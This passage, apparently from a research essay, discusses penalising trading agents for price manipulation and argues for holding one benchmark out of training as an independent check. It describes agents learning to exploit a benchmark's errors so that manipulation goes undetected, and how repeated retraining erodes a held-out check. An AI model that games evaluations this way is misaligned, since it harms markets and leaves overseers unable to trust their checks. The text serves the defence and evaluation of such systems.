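More recent work has not filled this gap. Tsaknaki and colleagues suggest adding rules against manipulation to trading algorithms, but leave that for future research. The closest recent comparison of agents trained with and without a penalty is in *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026). Its agents divided money among ten funds under six rules that changed with market conditions. For example, an agent had to hold at least 40 per cent in shares in a rising market and at most 30 per cent in a crisis.

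In tests by Yıldız and colleagues on data from 2021 to 2026, agents trained only for returns broke at least one rule on 96 to 98 per cent of days. With a penalty in the reward, the figure was 33.4 per cent. The researchers reduced it to 4.8 per cent by adding a term to the training objective that estimates how likely the agent's own allocation is to satisfy the rules. They could measure violations exactly because the rules depended only on the agent's holdings, so a penalty can leave many violations even without benchmark error. They also assumed that the agents' trades don't move prices, so their results don't show how well a gap penalty would work.

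### Training on the benchmark or holding it back

A developer could also leave the benchmark out of the reward and use it only to reject agents after training. Training would then not reward the agent for exploiting the benchmark's errors. But this works only if enough of the trained agents don't create artificial prices.

Suppose the benchmark rejects 80 per cent of the agents that distort prices and 10 per cent of those that don't. If 300 of 1,000 agents distort prices, 60 of them pass along with 630 of the others, so about 9 per cent of the agents that pass distort prices. If 950 of 1,000 distort prices, 190 of them pass along with 45 of the others, so the share rises to about 81 per cent. The second case is more likely in a market where manipulation is the most profitable strategy and the agents learn only from profit.

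Putting the benchmark in the reward can make honest agents more common, but it also makes the benchmark less useful as a check. Suppose the penalty reduces the number of distorting agents from 950 to 300, but those 300 have all learned to exploit the benchmark's errors, so it can no longer identify them. If a second benchmark that the developer kept out of training rejects 80 per cent of them, about 9 per cent of the agents that pass will distort prices. If the second benchmark shares most of the first one's errors and rejects only 20 per cent of them, the figure is 28 per cent.

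This is a good reason to train on one benchmark and keep another for testing. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay about language models, makes the same general recommendation, because measures of good behaviour are much more useful for evaluation if developers have not trained on them.

The two benchmarks should have different sources of error. For training in a simulator, the developer can use the exact no-trade price from shared-noise replay, which is misleading only if the simulator's rules are wrong. For the independent check, the developer can fit an impact formula to randomised orders from the firm's real trading and apply it to the trained agent's simulated orders. This formula may be inaccurate for unusual orders, but it doesn't depend on the simulator's rules for how prices respond. If the benchmarks disagree about a type of order, the firm can run a small experiment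 with real orders of that type before it lets the agent trade.

Repeated use also weakens the independent check. Suppose the developer changes the training slightly after each failure and tries again, but every version still distorts prices. If each version has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five will pass is 67 per cent. The developer should therefore decide in advance how many attempts to allow and what counts as a pass. After a failure, the developer should look for the cause, such as a wrong impact rule in the simulator. Adding the second benchmark to the reward might produce an agent that passes, but the firm would then need a new independent check.
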